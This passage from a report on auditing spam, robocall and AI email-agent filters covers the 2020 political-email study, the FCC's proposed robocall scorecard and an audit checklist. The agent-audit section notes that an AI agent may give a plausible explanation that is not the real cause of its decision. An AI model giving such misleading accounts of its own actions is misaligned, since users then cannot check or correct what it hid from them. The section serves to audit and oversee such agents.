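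A phone company could reduce the harm by ignoring a call's country of origin when the customer regularly calls that country or gets calls from it. It could also start by labeling foreign calls, since the FCC separately proposes to make sure people know when a call comes from abroad. Before using foreign origin to block calls, the company should measure the filter's false-positive rate on wanted foreign calls with and without that signal.

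### Political email and the 2020 election

The best-known outside check of how filters treat different groups looked at political email. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo before the 2020 US election and signed them up for candidates' mailing lists. The accounts received more than 318,000 emails from July to November.

In accounts where nobody acted on the mail, Gmail sent about 68% of Republican candidates' emails to spam, compared with 8% of Democratic candidates' emails. Outlook sent about 75% of Republican emails and 96% of Democratic emails to spam. Yahoo also filtered more Democratic email, by about 14 percentage points.

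The researchers then tested the effect of users' behavior, such as reading emails or moving them out of the spam folder. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, told the Washington Post in 2022 that Gmail's bias almost disappeared under normal use, while the bias at Outlook and Yahoo did not. Google replied that political affiliation does not affect how Gmail sorts mail, and that the filter adapts to what each user does.

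The results led to years of disputes. The Federal Election Commission dismissed a Republican complaint about Gmail in January 2023. A federal court dismissed the Republican National Committee's lawsuit against Google that August and an amended version in July 2024. In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law.

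The study is good evidence that the filters treated the two parties' mail very differently in new accounts, but it doesn't show that anyone designed them to. A filter that learns from complaints could produce the same gap if one party's campaigns bought more address lists or used mailing services with worse reputations. The 68% also isn't a false-positive rate, because researchers signed up for the mail and nobody knows how much of it ordinary subscribers wanted.

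A fairer check would use both new accounts and accounts with a history. The operator could also publish, for each group, how often people moved messages out of spam and how often they reported delivered messages as spam. If users moved Republican emails out of spam far more often, that would suggest a mistake in the filter, while similar rates would support Google's explanation.

### Auditing a personal AI agent

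Personal agents are harder to check because each user gives different instructions. One person wants to see every invoice and another wants to see none, so a vendor's average error rate is a poor guide to how often the agent makes mistakes for either of them.

A single mailbox also provides little data. By the rule of three, showing that an agent hides less than 0.2% of wanted messages takes 1,500 wanted messages without a mistake. A user who gets 20 a day would need 75 days. If the vendor replaces the model every month or two, the test may never finish, because the results for the old model may not apply to the new one.

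A more practical check is to run the old and new versions on copies of the last month's mail before an update takes effect, with no power to send or delete anything. The user then looks only at messages that the new version would hide and the old one showed. If there are 12 of those among 600 wanted messages, reading the list takes less than half a minute. The user should also check a few hidden messages at random to catch mistakes that both versions make. The same test is useful after the user changes the instructions, since an agent told to "hide sales pitches" may also hide quotes the user asked for.

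Vendors can test at a larger scale by inventing a few hundred users with different instructions and mailboxes and running every new model on all of them. Both vendors and users should include test messages with text written to influence the agent's decision.

To make these checks possible, ordinary software should record the following each time an agent hides, archives, declines or leaves out a message:

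- an identifier for the message, with its sender and time
- the action, and whether the user approved it
- the user's instructions at that moment
- the version of the model and of the vendor's own prompt
- any score the model gave
- whether a summary or notice mentioned the message
- any later correction by the user

The record should also count the messages the agent looked at and left alone, because nobody can calculate a false-positive rate without that count. An agent's explanation of a decision can help a user understand it, but the model may produce a plausible reason that wasn't the real cause. The identifier usually makes a second copy of the text unnecessary, but if the agent can delete messages, the software has to keep a copy long enough for the user to find a mistake. The user should be able to read and export the whole record.

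### A public scorecard for phone companies

Phone customers may soon be able to compare their companies' filters. On September 2, 2026, the FCC asked for comments on a public scorecard that would rate how well phone companies protect customers from illegal robocalls. Comments were due by September 22 and replies by October 2. The FCC says the scorecard would not impose new rules or determine whether a company has obeyed existing ones.

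The FCC gives the false-positive rate as one possible measure. Reporting this rate separately from the number of blocked calls is better than counting blocked calls alone, which would reward a company for blocking everything.

The main difficulty is finding the data. The FCC suggests using phone companies' own records, firms that analyze calls, complaints to government agencies and other third parties, and asks whether these sources are unbiased. But the notice proposes no new collection of information, and FCC staff say that in their informal talks they won't ask for more than companies already produce. A company that doesn't test its filter can't report its actual false-positive rate. Unless some companies volunteer to measure it, the score will probably depend on complaints, which would favor companies whose customers don't know what they missed.

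The FCC also asks whether to combine the measures into one score. That could mislead customers badly. Suppose the score is the average of the share of illegal calls stopped and the share of wanted calls delivered:

| | Illegal calls stopped | Wanted calls delivered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 99.8% | 94.9 |
| Company B | 94% | 97% | 95.5 |

Company B gets the higher score, although it blocks 15 times as many wanted calls. For every 1,000 illegal and 1,000 wanted calls, it blocks 40 more illegal calls and 28 more wanted calls. With the earlier λ of 2.6 for unknown callers, the harm from blocking those wanted calls outweighs the benefit of blocking the illegal ones. The scorecard should show the two measures side by side.

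The FCC could use test calls to measure independently how often companies block wanted calls. It would need to place about 39,000 calls to each company to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that blocks 0.2% of wanted calls from one that blocks 0.3%. The calls would have to come from many more numbers than the 561 in the Number Sentry study. Hospitals, schools and banks could supply records of calls their customers had agreed to receive. The new blocking code, 603+, would help them separate blocked calls from unanswered ones.

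The FCC proposes to rate only companies that sell phone service to the public, so the scorecard would miss calls that a handset or an app stops. The FCC also asks whether companies should be able to review their data before publication. They should be able to correct factual errors, but the FCC should set the method in advance so that nobody can argue for a more flattering denominator after seeing the results.

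### An audit checklist

The triggers below are suggested starting points. An operator should replace them with limits based on its own traffic and costs, and name the person who has to act on each one.

| Measure | How often | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, from random samples or test messages | Monthly | The 95% upper limit exceeds the target |
| Wanted share of the blocked messages closest to the threshold | Monthly | It exceeds 1 / (1 + λ), which is 10% when λ is 9 |
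| Share of messages that were unwanted at each score | Monthly, and after every model change | It differs from the score by more than the margin of error |
| False-positive rate for each group of senders | Quarterly | A group is above three times the average in two separate samples |
| Unwanted messages a new rule stops for each wanted one | At every stage of release | The number is below λ |
| Blocks for each sender | Hourly | They reach ten times the usual number, and at least ten messages |
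| Blocks of people the recipient has written to, by rule | Hourly | They double |
| Time needed to withdraw a rule and restore its blocked messages | Twice a year, as a drill | It exceeds a quarter of the time the operator keeps messages |
| Share of known mistakes that users had reported | Quarterly | It falls by half |
| Share of recipients who open the junk folder within two days | Quarterly | It falls by a fifth, in which case recalculate λ |
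| Disputes decided within two business days | Weekly | Fewer than 95% are |
| Messages that a personal agent's new version would hide and the old one showed | Before every update or change of instructions | Any comes from a known contact |
| Time from repairing a fault to telling the people affected | After every incident | It exceeds one day |
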